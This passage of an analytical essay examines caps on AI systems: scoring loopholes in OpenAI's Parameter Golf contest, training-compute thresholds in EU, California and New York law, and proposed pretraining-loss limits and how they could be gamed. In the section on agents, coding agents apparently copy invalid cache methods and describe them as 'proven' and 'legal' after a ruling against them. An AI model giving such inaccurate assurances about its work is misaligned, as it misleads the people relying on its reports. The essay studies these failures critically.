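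The test text was a fixed set of web pages. For each token, the program gave a probability p to the token that actually came next, and the score was

bits per byte = (sum over all tokens of log₂(1/p)) / (number of bytes in the text).

Dividing by bytes let entrants choose their own vocabulary. A token covers about 2.4 bytes on average with a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens, and about 3.7 bytes with 8,192.

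OpenAI's baseline model scored 1.22. *Parameter Golf* (Paudel and Sheshappanavar, 2026) analyses 2,037 pull requests and gives 1.058 as the best verified score within the deadline. The test text is 152.6 million bytes long (joshuaswanson, *Record*), so the improvement shortens its encoded form from about 23.4 to 20.2 million bytes.

### What the limit left out

The byte count didn't include the installed software libraries or the work of finding good settings. Entrants could tune a model over many runs before submitting it, but they couldn't secretly try thousands of random seeds and keep the one that scored best. The organizers admitted there was "no perfectly clean line" between this kind of seed search and allowed tuning.

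Other techniques used more time instead of more bytes. In depth recurrence, a program runs the same layers several times, which makes the network deeper without storing more weights. Sliding-window evaluation leaves the model unchanged and gives each token more context. The standard method cut the text into blocks of 1,024 tokens, so a token had on average only 512 earlier tokens as context. With overlapping windows that advance 64 tokens at a time, each scored token has 960. This improved the score by 0.032 but took 16 times as many passes through the network. The ten-minute limit restricted how much extra computation such methods could use.

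The FAQ restricts evaluation but doesn't limit working memory. Eight H100s have 640 GB of memory in total, 40,000 times the size of the submitted file. A program could store information from the test text there. Even at 1.058 bits per byte, the text amounts to 20 MB of information, so a program could in principle gain more information during the test than its submitted file contains.

### Learning from text already scored

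One way to use this material is *test-time training*, in which the program keeps adjusting its weights during evaluation. OpenAI accepted an early version by the participant samacqua. That program scores a chunk of a document, trains on it, then scores the next chunk. It adjusts only a small set of added weights and resets them at the start of each document. OpenAI describes such methods as valid but says they needed careful review.

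This is legitimate as compression because the order of the steps means a decoder could rebuild the added weights from the text it had already recovered. Compressors that train a network as they run work the same way.

Test-time training stays within the cap if 16 MB limits only what an entrant may bring to the test. But if the score is meant to measure how much knowledge fits in a 16 MB model, the result is misleading, because later predictions also depend on weights outside the submitted file. A device with very little working memory might be unable to run such a program.

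The organizers applied a similar rule to calibration text, which a program uses to decide how to round its weights to fewer bits. Entrants could not use training text for this at evaluation time without counting it toward the size limit. The participant abaybektursun instead had the trained model write its own calibration text, which brings in no outside information because it comes entirely from weights that already count.

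### Tables of word sequences

A program can also remember text without changing any weights. An *n-gram* is a sequence of n tokens, and an *n-gram cache* records which tokens have followed each n-gram so far. If a cookie notice appears on hundreds of web pages, the cache soon predicts its wording almost perfectly.

On 25 March, *Podracing* (newjordan, 2026) combined a model with a cache of five-token sequences. It gave the model's probability a weight of 80 per cent and the cache's 20 per cent, and added tokens to the cache only after scoring them. The score improved from 1.120 to 1.046. The cache had 4,194,304 slots, so at four bytes per slot a single table of counts would take 16.8 million bytes, more than the whole artifact. The cache did not count towards the limit because the program built it during evaluation.

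An organizer, valerio-oai, closed the entry because it lacked logs and appeared to use training data during evaluation, but called the cache "directionally legal" and invited a new submission. valerio-oai also noticed that the program calculated the combined probability only for the token that actually came next, and took this for a shortcut that merely saved computation.

Better scores followed within hours. lukacf's *Record* (2026) used shorter sequences when the cache had no match for a longer one, and relied more on the cache when the model was uncertain. Its score fell from 1.116 to 1.024. A day later, RoyiRa's *Record* (2026) reported a score of 0.1003 for a model that scored 1.127 by itself. The artifact was within the 16 MB limit, and evaluation took up to 593 of the permitted 600 seconds.

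By 27 March, OpenAI's *Pull requests* (2026) listed entries with claimed scores of 0.0881 and 0.00000035. At the lower score, all 152.6 million bytes of the test text would fit into about 53 bits, less space than seven letters of ordinary text. That day, valerio-oai disallowed the hashed caches that most of these entries relied on.

### Why the scores were wrong

The ruling was about how the programs calculated probabilities, not about remembering text they had already scored. An ordinary cache estimates a token's probability by dividing the number of times the token followed the current sequence by the number of times that sequence occurred. The counts for all possible next tokens add up to the count for the sequence, so the probabilities add up to 1.

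To save time and space, the entrants' programs stored counts in *hash tables*, which use a formula to turn each sequence into a slot number. Unrelated sequences often share a slot. One table held counts for sequences, and another held counts for sequences together with the token that followed. The slot in the second table therefore depended on the next token, which the program was supposed to predict.

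The effect is large when the tables fill up. The test text has roughly 60 million tokens in the smaller vocabulary. If a program enters all of them into tables with 4.2 million slots, the average slot in each table ends up with a count of about 15. Even if a token never followed a given sequence, the slot for the pair may then hold a count near 15, and the slot for the sequence alone also holds about 15. The program divides the first count by the second and gets a probability close to 1. It would get a similar result for almost any other token, but it only looks up the correct one.

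Suppose each of the 1,024 tokens would receive a probability of 0.9 if the program looked it up. The reported cost of the correct token is

log₂(1/0.9) = 0.15 bits.

But the 1,024 probabilities add up to 921.6. Dividing by that total gives each token a probability of 0.9/921.6 = 1/1,024, so the real cost is

log₂(1,024) = 10 bits.

At 2.4 bytes per token, the program would report 0.06 bits per byte instead of the correct 4.2. Random guessing would also score 4.2, because a table that treats all tokens alike contains no information about which token comes next.

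Combining the cache with a good model doesn't remove the error. If each has a weight of one half, the correct token gets a probability of at least 0.45 even when the model gives it almost none. A note in lukacf's entry states that the combined probabilities sum to 1, but that would require the cache's own probabilities to sum to 1, and they don't.

A program may use the correct token to read one value from a finished list of probabilities, since every scoring method has to do that, but these entries never produced such a list. According to a review in lukacf's thread, the organizer suggested a legal alternative in which the program finds the slot from the earlier tokens alone, then uses the slot's contents to adjust the probabilities of the whole vocabulary.

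Counting the tables toward the 16 MB limit would not have fixed the scores. *Record* (AnirudhRahul, 2026) packed tables built from training text into the artifact, so their bytes counted, and still reported a score of 0.0498. At that score, the test text would compress to less than a megabyte.

### Using the test text too early

Some entrants scored text after their programs had already learned from it. The program in *Record* (himanshudongre, 2026) starts with an empty cache, so its first chunk scored 1.15 bits per byte, while the 63rd and last scored 0.12. The program then scored the first 15 chunks again with the full cache, which brought the overall score to 0.1434.

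The entrant argued that the model itself hadn't changed, and compared the method to rereading the first chapter after finishing the book. But someone decoding the text needs the first chunk before the later ones, so they can't use a cache built from chunks that are still encoded. The organizer rejected the entry because the second pass leaked evaluation tokens. The improvement from 1.15 to 0.12 also isn't reliable evidence of learning, because as a hashed cache fills up, collisions can raise its probabilities even if it has learned nothing useful.

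minh-stakc (2026), in *Record*, repeatedly trained on each document and counted only the scores from the last round. This took the score from 1.126 to about 0.82, and the organizer called it "equivalent to training on test".

SLOT leaves the model unchanged but tunes a small set of additional numbers on the tokens it is about to score. In *Return to the Competition*, Maio describes fitting 1,536 numbers to 96 tokens at a time. At 16 bits each, those numbers can hold 24,576 bits, while identifying 96 tokens from a vocabulary of 1,024 takes at most 960 bits, so there was ample room to store the answers. Maio's score reached 0.7406 with 48 rounds of tuning and 0.6633 with 64, though Maio considered the 64-round run too aggressive to submit.

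Maio then tuned only on tokens the program had already scored, and got 1.1775, compared with 1.1602 without tuning. Lower is better, so by these figures tuning made the score slightly worse, though Maio counts it as an improvement. resouer (2026) did better with a different way of tuning on earlier tokens, which reached 1.0046. The participant had withdrawn an earlier entry that scored 0.9300 after it failed another participant's test, which changes a token in the text and checks whether predictions change where they shouldn't.

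### Agents copied invalid entries

Most entrants said they had used coding agents. OpenAI found that other agents sometimes copied and developed ideas from invalid entries with unusually good reported scores. An agent found lukacf's version of the cache in a single research session with 12 experiments.

lukacf's thread links to another participant's code change from the same day, written with Anthropic's Claude, which adds both of lukacf's improvements. Its description says the method complies with the rules because the weight given to the cache depends only on the model's own predictions. This was true of the weight, but the error was in the probability it multiplied. A change of 28 March, linked from RoyiRa's thread and also written with Claude, still describes a related cache as "proven" and "legal", a day after the ruling. An agent that looks for methods with good scores has little reason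 to doubt one that produces them, and a written assurance that the method is legal is easy to copy along with the code.

OpenAI sometimes received hundreds of submissions a day and could not inspect them all by hand, so it built a triage bot, based on its coding agent Codex, that monitored new submissions and flagged some for human review. OpenAI also says it reproduced every entry on the record leaderboard.

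Participants built their own checkers. MatoTeziTanka wrote one that searches code for suspicious patterns, based on about 65 earlier manual reviews. On 11 April it found the line in lukacf's script where the correct token enters the slot number. According to the accompanying review, the organizers had closed more than 15 entries for this pattern. Entrants who resubmitted without the cache scored about 1.10 to 1.15. Such a checker finds known mistakes quickly but may miss them in unfamiliar code.

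Participants also judged entries by four conditions, which *Legality clarification* applies to a group of disputed submissions:

1. The probabilities for a token may depend only on the artifact and on earlier tokens.
2. They must cover the whole official vocabulary and add up to 1.
3. The program must score a token before learning from it.
4. It must go through the text once, from beginning to end, without rescoring.

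These are the conditions under which someone could decode the text. An entry to the Hutter Prize has to restore the original file, which automatically exposes false probabilities. In Parameter Golf, the script only calculated how long the encoded text would be, and nobody had to decode it.

### The dispute over bytes

In late April a new group of entries combined a neural network with PPM, an older compression method that predicts the next byte from what followed the same few bytes earlier. Their reported scores ranged from about 0.85 to 1.01. PPM learned only from bytes it had already scored, so the entries appeared to meet the conditions about order.

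The network predicts tokens and PPM predicts bytes, so to combine them, the entrants spread each token's probability evenly over its bytes. If a token has n bytes and probability p, each byte gets p^(1/n). Multiplying these together gives p again, so the network's score doesn't change when PPM is switched off.

*Legality clarification* asked whether the second condition refers to tokens or bytes. It argued that the entries were valid if the condition meant bytes, because both sets of probabilities would add up to 1. *PPM-D byte-level scoring is not a valid probability distribution*, by leon2k2k2k, shows that the network's byte probabilities don't add up to 1, an argument first made by a participant called sharpobject. Suppose there are three tokens. Two have two bytes each, begin with "a" and have a probability of 0.25 each. The third is the single byte "b", with a probability of 0.5. The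 method gives "a" a probability of √0.25 + √0.25 = 1 and "b" a probability of 0.5, for a total of 1.5. The correct probability of "a" is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5.

leon2k2k2k then tested the same PPM settings with correct byte probabilities, which come from adding up the probabilities of all tokens that could still follow.

| Method | Bits per byte |
|---|---|
| Network alone | 1.083 |
| Network and PPM, probabilities spread evenly | 1.032 |
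| Network and PPM, correct byte probabilities | 1.121 |

PPM appeared to help only because the entrants had divided each token's bits evenly among its bytes. For example, the network encoded the token " today", which includes the leading space, in 12.8 bits in one sentence. Even division assigns 2.1 of those bits to the space, but the correct figure is 0.01 because the network was almost certain that a space would come next. PPM also predicts the space easily, so it appears to save bits that the network didn't actually need for the space. Adding PPM reduced the token's total to 7.0 bits under even division, but raised it to 13.0 when the correct byte probabilities were used.

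joshuaswanson's entry reported a score of 0.943. In its thread, the organizer cocohearts wrote that the entry wasn't valid as a record because it didn't produce a complete distribution over the official tokens before the correct one was known. cocohearts also objected that the entrant appeared to have chosen the PPM settings by trying them on the test text. On one model's output, this tuning had improved the score from 1.004 to 0.937. Four settings can't store much of a 152-million-byte text, so the incorrect probabilities were probably the bigger problem, but tuning on the test text still makes the score weaker evidence of performance on new text.

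### How much legitimate memory helped

The invalid scores make it hard to tell how much a correctly calculated cache would improve the score. Idan3011 (2026) calculated cache probabilities for all 1,024 tokens and reported 0.3922, compared with 1.1478 for the model without the cache. But such a score is valid only if the program also divides each probability by their total. A code change linked from that entry corrects this step in another participant's cache.

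Paudel and Sheshappanavar conclude that n-gram methods helped even strong entries. Among 429 submissions with scores below 1.10, those that fell back on shorter sequences, as lukacf's did, scored 0.080 better on average than the rest. The analysis leaves out 48 entries with scores below 0.9 because of suspected leakage, but that cut-off would not remove an entry like lukacf's, which scored 1.024 with faulty probabilities. Entrants reported most of the 1,430 scores in the study themselves. Some or all of the apparent advantage may therefore come from the scoring error.

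Verified gains from memory were much smaller. A form of test-time training helped lower the record from 1.061 to 1.058 in the last days of the contest. Among strong entries, the two most common forms had a slightly negative association with the score, though so many of these entries used them that the comparison is weak. Paudel and Sheshappanavar found no verified score below 1.0.

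## Capping training compute or pretraining loss

Parameter Golf limited the size of the submitted file. Laws on advanced AI instead impose duties based on the compute used to make a model, and in November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed limits based on how well a model predicts text after pretraining. Under either scheme, the uncounted work may be in another model's training, in a later stage of the same model's training, or in the computation the model does in use, rather than mainly in calls that the capped model makes. Developers still have a reason to move work there, because it adds nothing to the counted figure.

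### Why laws count training compute

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, explains why regulators chose training compute. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, when there is no finished model to test, and a company that rents out processors may be able to confirm the amount without seeing trade secrets. Training compute also rises with spending, so the regulatory duties fall on the developers with the most money.

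However, the link between training compute and capability has weakened. Better methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Models such as OpenAI's o1 also improve their answers by computing for longer when they respond, and many models now learn from text that other models wrote. Erben and colleagues therefore recommend using a threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, not to mark a fixed level of capability. The EU AI Act provides for updates to its threshold as technology changes.

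机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said most Claude models released in 2026 each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and often far less. They include models that advanced the frontier. With training this efficient, a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, the figure that legislators in California and New York chose, could miss some of the most capable models in the world.

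The EU's lower threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP creates only a presumption of systemic risk. A provider can contest it, and the Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk by a separate route, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). An inaccurate count therefore matters less than it would under a strict limit, as long as someone notices the models that fall below the threshold.

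### What three laws count

In its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025, the European Commission says that providers should, as a general rule, count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. This includes compute used for fine-tuning (further training for particular tasks or behaviour) and for generating synthetic data that the public can't access. If a developer merges several models by combining their parameters, the compute used to train each of them also counts.

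Providers may leave out of the compute count the training of "parent" models used in distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. They may also leave out auxiliary models, such as a reward model that scores answers during training. Research is exempt if it improves the model only through "lessons learnt by humans", for instance when an experiment leads to a more efficient training method. This wording doesn't settle whether research is exempt when an AI agent runs the experiment and applies the lesson itself.

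The guidelines allow compute estimates to be off by up to 30 per cent of the reported figure. A provider whose model took 10²⁵ FLOP could report 7.7 × 10²⁴ and stay within the margin. The margin is meant for honest error, since the guidelines require providers to give their best estimate and document their assumptions. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the power to impose them starts on 2 August 2026.

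A company that modifies somebody else's model may legally become its provider. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that the usual test is whether the modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. For a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the threshold is 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The test determines who has legal duties, but it also shows why a regulator can't look only at the last company's training run.

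California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and in effect since January 2026, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The definition doesn't mention synthetic data or teacher models.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 treated teacher models differently. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost above $100 million, and any model distilled from one of them if the distilled model's own compute cost exceeded $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law, so the June text is most useful here as an example of drafting.

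| | EU AI Act with the 2025 guidelines | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million |
| Synthetic data | Counts unless publicly accessible | Not specified | Not specified |
| Teacher's training | Exempt | Not specified | Not added, but a separate test covers distilled models |
| Fine-tuning | Counts | Counts | Not specified |
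| Inference after release | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |

The EU's training compute figure includes some inference, because it counts the compute used to run a model that generates private training data. Once the trained model is on the market, a user can have it reason for a minute or a day without changing the figure.

### The distillation loophole

A small model can learn a lot from a large model's answers. If the rules don't count the compute used to train the large model, or *teacher*, the small *student* appears to have taken little compute to train. Casper and colleagues call this the distillation loophole and warn that accounting standards that leave it open may have very limited effect.

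Suppose a developer trains a teacher with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The teacher then writes 2 trillion tokens of private training text. The developer keeps the better half and trains a student with 30 billion parameters on it, together with 9 trillion tokens of ordinary text. With the usual estimates of 6 FLOP per parameter per token for training and 2 for running a model, the work comes to:

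- Training the teacher: 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP
- Writing the text: 2 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP
- Training the student: 6 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹³ = 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The total is 3.94 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly four times the EU threshold. Excluding the teacher's training, it is 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of the threshold.

| What the rule counts | Total in FLOP | Share of the EU threshold |
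|---|---|---|
| Commission, if the developer publishes the teacher's text | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | 18% |
| Commission, if the text stays private | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 34% |
| Casper and colleagues, if the teacher is another developer's open model | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 34% |
| Casper and colleagues, if the developer trained the teacher | 3.94 × 10²⁵ | 394% |

The first row follows from the exemption for publicly accessible synthetic data. As worded, the exemption would let a developer almost halve the count in this example by putting the text online, although competitors could then use it too.

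Casper and colleagues praised the Commission's draft guidelines for counting the compute used to train a teacher model. A 2024 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, didn't count it. The Commission's final guidelines exempt the training of parent models, so they now match the companies' rule on this point. Technology's Legal Edge says that the original model's compute does count for a distilled version. Its comment concerns whether a model is general-purpose at all, and it is hard to reconcile with the annex, which explicitly exempts the parent's training.

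Casper and colleagues would count all the compute a developer uses in developing the final system, including data curation, calculations that the hardware repeats to save memory, and project branches the developer later abandons. They think that leaving out repeated calculations and abandoned branches, as earlier guidelines recommended, would let developers hide large parts of their work. The Commission exempts recomputation to save memory and failed experiments with synthetic data.

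Casper and colleagues' exemption for open resources reopens part of the loophole. A developer who downloads somebody else's open teacher counts only the compute used to generate the teacher's text and train the student, as the third row of the table shows. The six-month rule for a developer's own releases applies to teachers as well as half-finished models. Without it, the developer in the example could remove 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the count by publishing the teacher a day before starting to train the student. The rule also covers formal partners, since Casper and colleagues treat companies that collaborate on a model as one developer. A developer can still get the exemption by waiting more than six months after releasing the teacher.

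Other companies' closed teacher models are another difficulty. The proposal counts the queries a developer buys, and allows estimates because the buyer seldom knows how much compute a query takes. It doesn't clearly say whether any of the compute the seller used for training counts too. Adding all of it would make little sense for a developer who bought a thousand answers, but adding none would exempt a student trained almost entirely on purchased text. Casper and colleagues also want a separate threshold for money, which would help here because the price of the queries is on the invoice. Having both thresholds also guards against developers avoiding one by switching between human-written text, which is expensive but takes no compute, and model-written text, which is cheap but takes compute.

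Even for a developer's own teacher, the rule ignores how much the student learned from it. The student in the example would get the same addition of 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP whether it learned from a trillion of the teacher's tokens or from a thousand. The June version of New York's act avoided this problem by not adding any compute. Its test was only whether the teacher was a frontier model and the student cost more than a minimum amount. That is easier to administer, but it treats a student just under the minimum as if it had no teacher.

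### The DeepSeek example

Casper and colleagues cite the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 to show that the loophole matters. They object that its widely quoted budget of $6 million makes the project look far cheaper than it was, because the figure leaves out the training of DeepSeek-R1, a more powerful model that V3 partly learned from.

DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report on V3 gives a training cost of $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million processor-hours at $2 each. This figure covers only the official training of V3, not earlier research or trial runs. According to the report, the company also used an internal R1 model to generate reasoning data for V3.

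The DeepSeek-V3 example shows that a widely quoted figure can leave out a teacher, but it is weak evidence that the teacher was the main omission. The R1 that DeepSeek released in January 2025 started from V3's own base model, and the company later put the additional cost of training R1 at $294,000. If the internal teacher was trained the same way, V3's total already includes most of the compute behind it, and adding the rest would raise the budget by about 5 per cent. The omitted research and trial runs may well have cost more than the teacher.

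Counting the teacher would probably not have changed V3's legal position in the EU either. V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The teacher would have had to add about twice that amount for the total to reach the threshold.

### A limit on how well a model predicts text

A different approach is to limit what comes out of training instead of what goes in. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed on 22 November that AI companies measure progress by *perplexity*. This describes how uncertain a model is about the next token in text it hasn't seen. If the model gives probability p to each token that actually comes next, then

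log-perplexity = average of ln(1/p)

and perplexity is e raised to that power. A log-perplexity of 0.69 corresponds to a perplexity of 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens at every step. The measure is the same as *pretraining loss*, the quantity that a language model minimizes in the first stage of its training. Apart from units, it differs from bits per byte only in dividing by the number of tokens instead of bytes.

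Pachocki published OpenAI's own measurements as a first step. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, describe 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on OpenAI code that was not in their training data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the proposal's main paragraph. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.7, and expects current ways of auditing a model's behaviour to work less well at that point. Under the proposal, developers would agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" and would not cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI,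 such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. OpenAI staff said afterwards that they weren't making a specific proposal, so most of the replies discuss a simple version in which nobody trains a model below a given perplexity.

For some purposes, a limit on pretraining loss is a better cap than a limit on compute. If a developer finds a way to reach the same loss with a tenth of the compute, a compute threshold would not account for the improvement, but a loss limit would apply as before. A loss limit also makes it unnecessary to trace whose compute budget covered a teacher model's training. If a student model learns to predict text well from a teacher's outputs during pretraining, its own loss will be low, however little compute its training used.

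But pretraining is only the first stage of training. In the second, reinforcement learning rewards a model for good answers and useful actions, such as solving a mathematical problem or repairing a program. Perplexity is measured on the *base model*, the model as it is after pretraining, so neither the second stage nor anything the finished model computes for its users affects it.

### Equal loss, unequal capability

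Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures, published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool. But Kaplan thinks loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit, and the first is that it leaves out reinforcement learning.

oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on the reply, lists Kaplan's numbers for four OpenAI models. The capability scores come from an internal Anthropic index.

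| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, loss fell by only 0.002, about a month's progress at OpenAI's rate before 2026, while the score rose by 22 points. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower, so a loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3. Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

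A competitor's internal index calls for some caution, but a public index from the research group Epoch AI gives similar results. On that index, o1 scores 142.67 and o3 scores 147.06. Epoch also finds that the best models have gained 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. At 14 points a year, the gap between GPT-4o and o3 equals about a year and a half of progress. Part of that gain comes from inference compute rather than reinforcement learning, because reasoning models write much more before they answer. The loss figure leaves out both.

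OpenAI's longer record supports the same conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in perplexity, although they were released almost three years apart. A loss limit just below GPT-4's level would have had little effect on OpenAI's main line of models through late 2025. It would have more effect now, because pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. How much a loss limit slows progress therefore depends on how much of that progress comes from pretraining, which developers can influence.

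Companies would probably move work from pretraining to later stages that the cap doesn't count. Kaplan's third drawback, as 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) reports it, is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, where the risk of misaligned behaviour may be greater. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Besides loss, Kaplan would therefore track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

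### How much progress a loss limit would leave

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure the uncounted part using 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov measured each base model's perplexity on text newer than any of the models' training data, and adjusted for differences in how the models split text into tokens. A linear formula that predicts each finished model's score on Epoch's index from its base model's log-perplexity and its release date accounts for 90 per cent of the variation in scores.

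The coefficient for the release date shows how fast scores rise when perplexity stays the same. It is 6.9 points a year, with a 95 per cent interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The best open models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year over the same era, so

6.9 / 13.3 = 52 per cent,

with an interval from 35 to 75 per cent. If the result carries over to a world with a perplexity limit, a year's worth of progress would take about 1.9 years instead. At the ends of the interval it would take 1.3 or 2.9 years. The type of text used to measure perplexity made little difference.

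Ivanov calls the transfer "far from given". The 19 models come from a period when developers were free to improve pretraining. If they could no longer do that, they would put more people and compute into the second stage, and scores at a fixed perplexity could rise faster than 6.9 points a year. Ivanov therefore says that the limit can *at most* halve the pace.

However, open models often learn from the outputs of stronger closed ones, so some of their gains at fixed perplexity may come from improvements in their teachers' pretraining. Those gains would shrink if the limit applied to the teachers too. The study can't separate these effects, and nobody has yet published a similar estimate for closed models.

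### Making the loss look worse

The second drawback Kaplan identifies is that developers could raise the measured loss while giving up almost no capability. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, gives a deliberately silly example. A model that never outputs the letter Z gives probability zero to every token that contains one. Since ln(1/0) is infinite, its perplexity is infinite on any text containing a Z, yet it could be extremely capable.

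In a less extreme version, a developer adds a dummy token to the vocabulary and trains the model to give it half the probability at every step. This halves the probability of every real token and raises log-perplexity by ln 2, or 0.69. A model with a log-perplexity of 0.69 would then score 1.38, which is worse than GPT-4o. The developer can recover the original model by ignoring the dummy token and doubling the other probabilities.

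The false scores in Parameter Golf were too low, and trying to decode the text would have exposed them. Decoding wouldn't expose the dummy token, because the probabilities still add up to 1 and the text can still be decoded, although the code wastes space. An inspector therefore has to look for ability the developer has hidden, not for arithmetic errors.

Larsen and colleagues suggest that technical auditors read the training code and data, then train the model a little further to see whether the loss drops suddenly. That would catch the dummy token at once. Evasion is harder to identify when the developer has an innocent explanation. For example, a company might train its model to predict several tokens at a time or to fill in gaps, or might use data that makes ordinary prediction worse in a way that further training can't easily undo. An auditor might be unable to tell whether this was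 evasion or research.

The choice of tokens can distort the loss per token even without bad intent. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. If two models both have a total loss of 700 on the same passage, but one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,400, their log-perplexities are 0.70 and 0.50. The second model would seem to be past Pachocki's window even though it predicts the passage no better. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes instead solves this. Parameter Golf did so, and OpenAI staff agreed it would not be hard.

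A common test text is also necessary. According to oaoage, each company now tests its models on its own code, so an outsider can compare the slopes of the curves but not their heights. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could assemble a shared dataset fairly easily. It would have to stay secret or be newer than the models, for the same reasons as in a compression contest.

### Whether a partial brake is worth having

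Larsen and colleagues summarize Pachocki's earlier list of four weaknesses in the measure. It is hard to compare across companies, it isn't tied to any evaluation that a developer could use to decide what to do, and it doesn't reflect advances outside pretraining. Its lowest possible value is also unknown, so nobody can say how close a given model is to the best possible prediction.

Larsen and colleagues aren't much troubled by the first, second or fourth problem. The missing link to evaluations and the unknown floor make it hard to decide when a limit should apply, but they believe the time to slow down is now. They worry more about the third, because existing base models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning alone to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build more capable systems despite the limit.

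Caps on training compute or pretraining loss add a problem that builds up over time, unlike those in the earlier examples of caps. A limit on finished models doesn't stop a company from discovering better training methods and leaving them unused. The company can then apply all of them at once if it breaks the limit or the limit ends. Somebody could also steal the methods. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes the same concern to Anthropic. This accumulated but unused progress is called an *overhang*, and most ways of slowing AI create some form of it. Moving compute away from capabilities research leaves processors that a company can move back, and a mandatory delay before release leaves finished models waiting.

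They conclude that the limit would be good, but less good than other proposals for slowing development. They would like it much better if it also restricted research on pretraining methods. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, goes further and calls perplexity a bad basis for a limit, preferring caps on compute or delays before deployment.

The argument for adopting a cap anyway is that a partial limit still slows progress. Ivanov notes that halving the rate of progress is better than doing nothing and might even be the right amount. Larsen and colleagues similarly argue that an overhang does net harm only if the later burst of progress outweighs the time gained before it. They add that crude gaming would probably come to light, and that companies that had agreed on one standard could tighten it. Leaving out reinforcement learning makes the limit incomplete, but in their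 view this does harm only if the limit crowds out something better.

Kaplan's third drawback is the strongest reply to that last step, because the harm it describes doesn't depend on crowding out. If the limit makes companies do more reinforcement learning than they otherwise would, and if that training is more likely to produce misaligned models, then progress is slower but each unit of it carries more risk. Neither side has measured how large this effect would be. Ivanov's estimate covers a period without any limit, so it can't be used to determine the size of the effect. Kaplan's evidence about faulty environments shows that the danger exists, but not that it exceeds the benefit of extra time.

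Combining a compute threshold with a loss limit would remove some of the incentive to hide computation. A compute threshold like California's counts reinforcement learning, which a loss limit leaves out, and adding a loss limit would account for efficiency gains that the threshold misses. Pachocki's phrase "other measurements" allows for such a combination. A developer who stayed within both limits could still let the finished model reason for longer, or have it call larger models as an orchestrator does.

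## Charging for calls or narrowing them

The designer of a cap can count subroutine calls toward it, so that moving work into a subroutine saves nothing. The designer can also restrict which queries a program may make, how often it may make them and how much output it gets back.

### When a call pays

With a price on calls, training or search looks for the program with the lowest value of

task loss + a × size + b × own compute + sum over call types of (price × number of calls).

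Own compute and the number of calls are averages per question. The weights a and b are the extra loss the designer would accept to save one bit and one operation, respectively.

Suppose the program can do a piece of work itself in w operations, or spend f operations on writing a query and reading the reply. If size and accuracy are the same either way, the call pays whenever

price + b × f < b × w.

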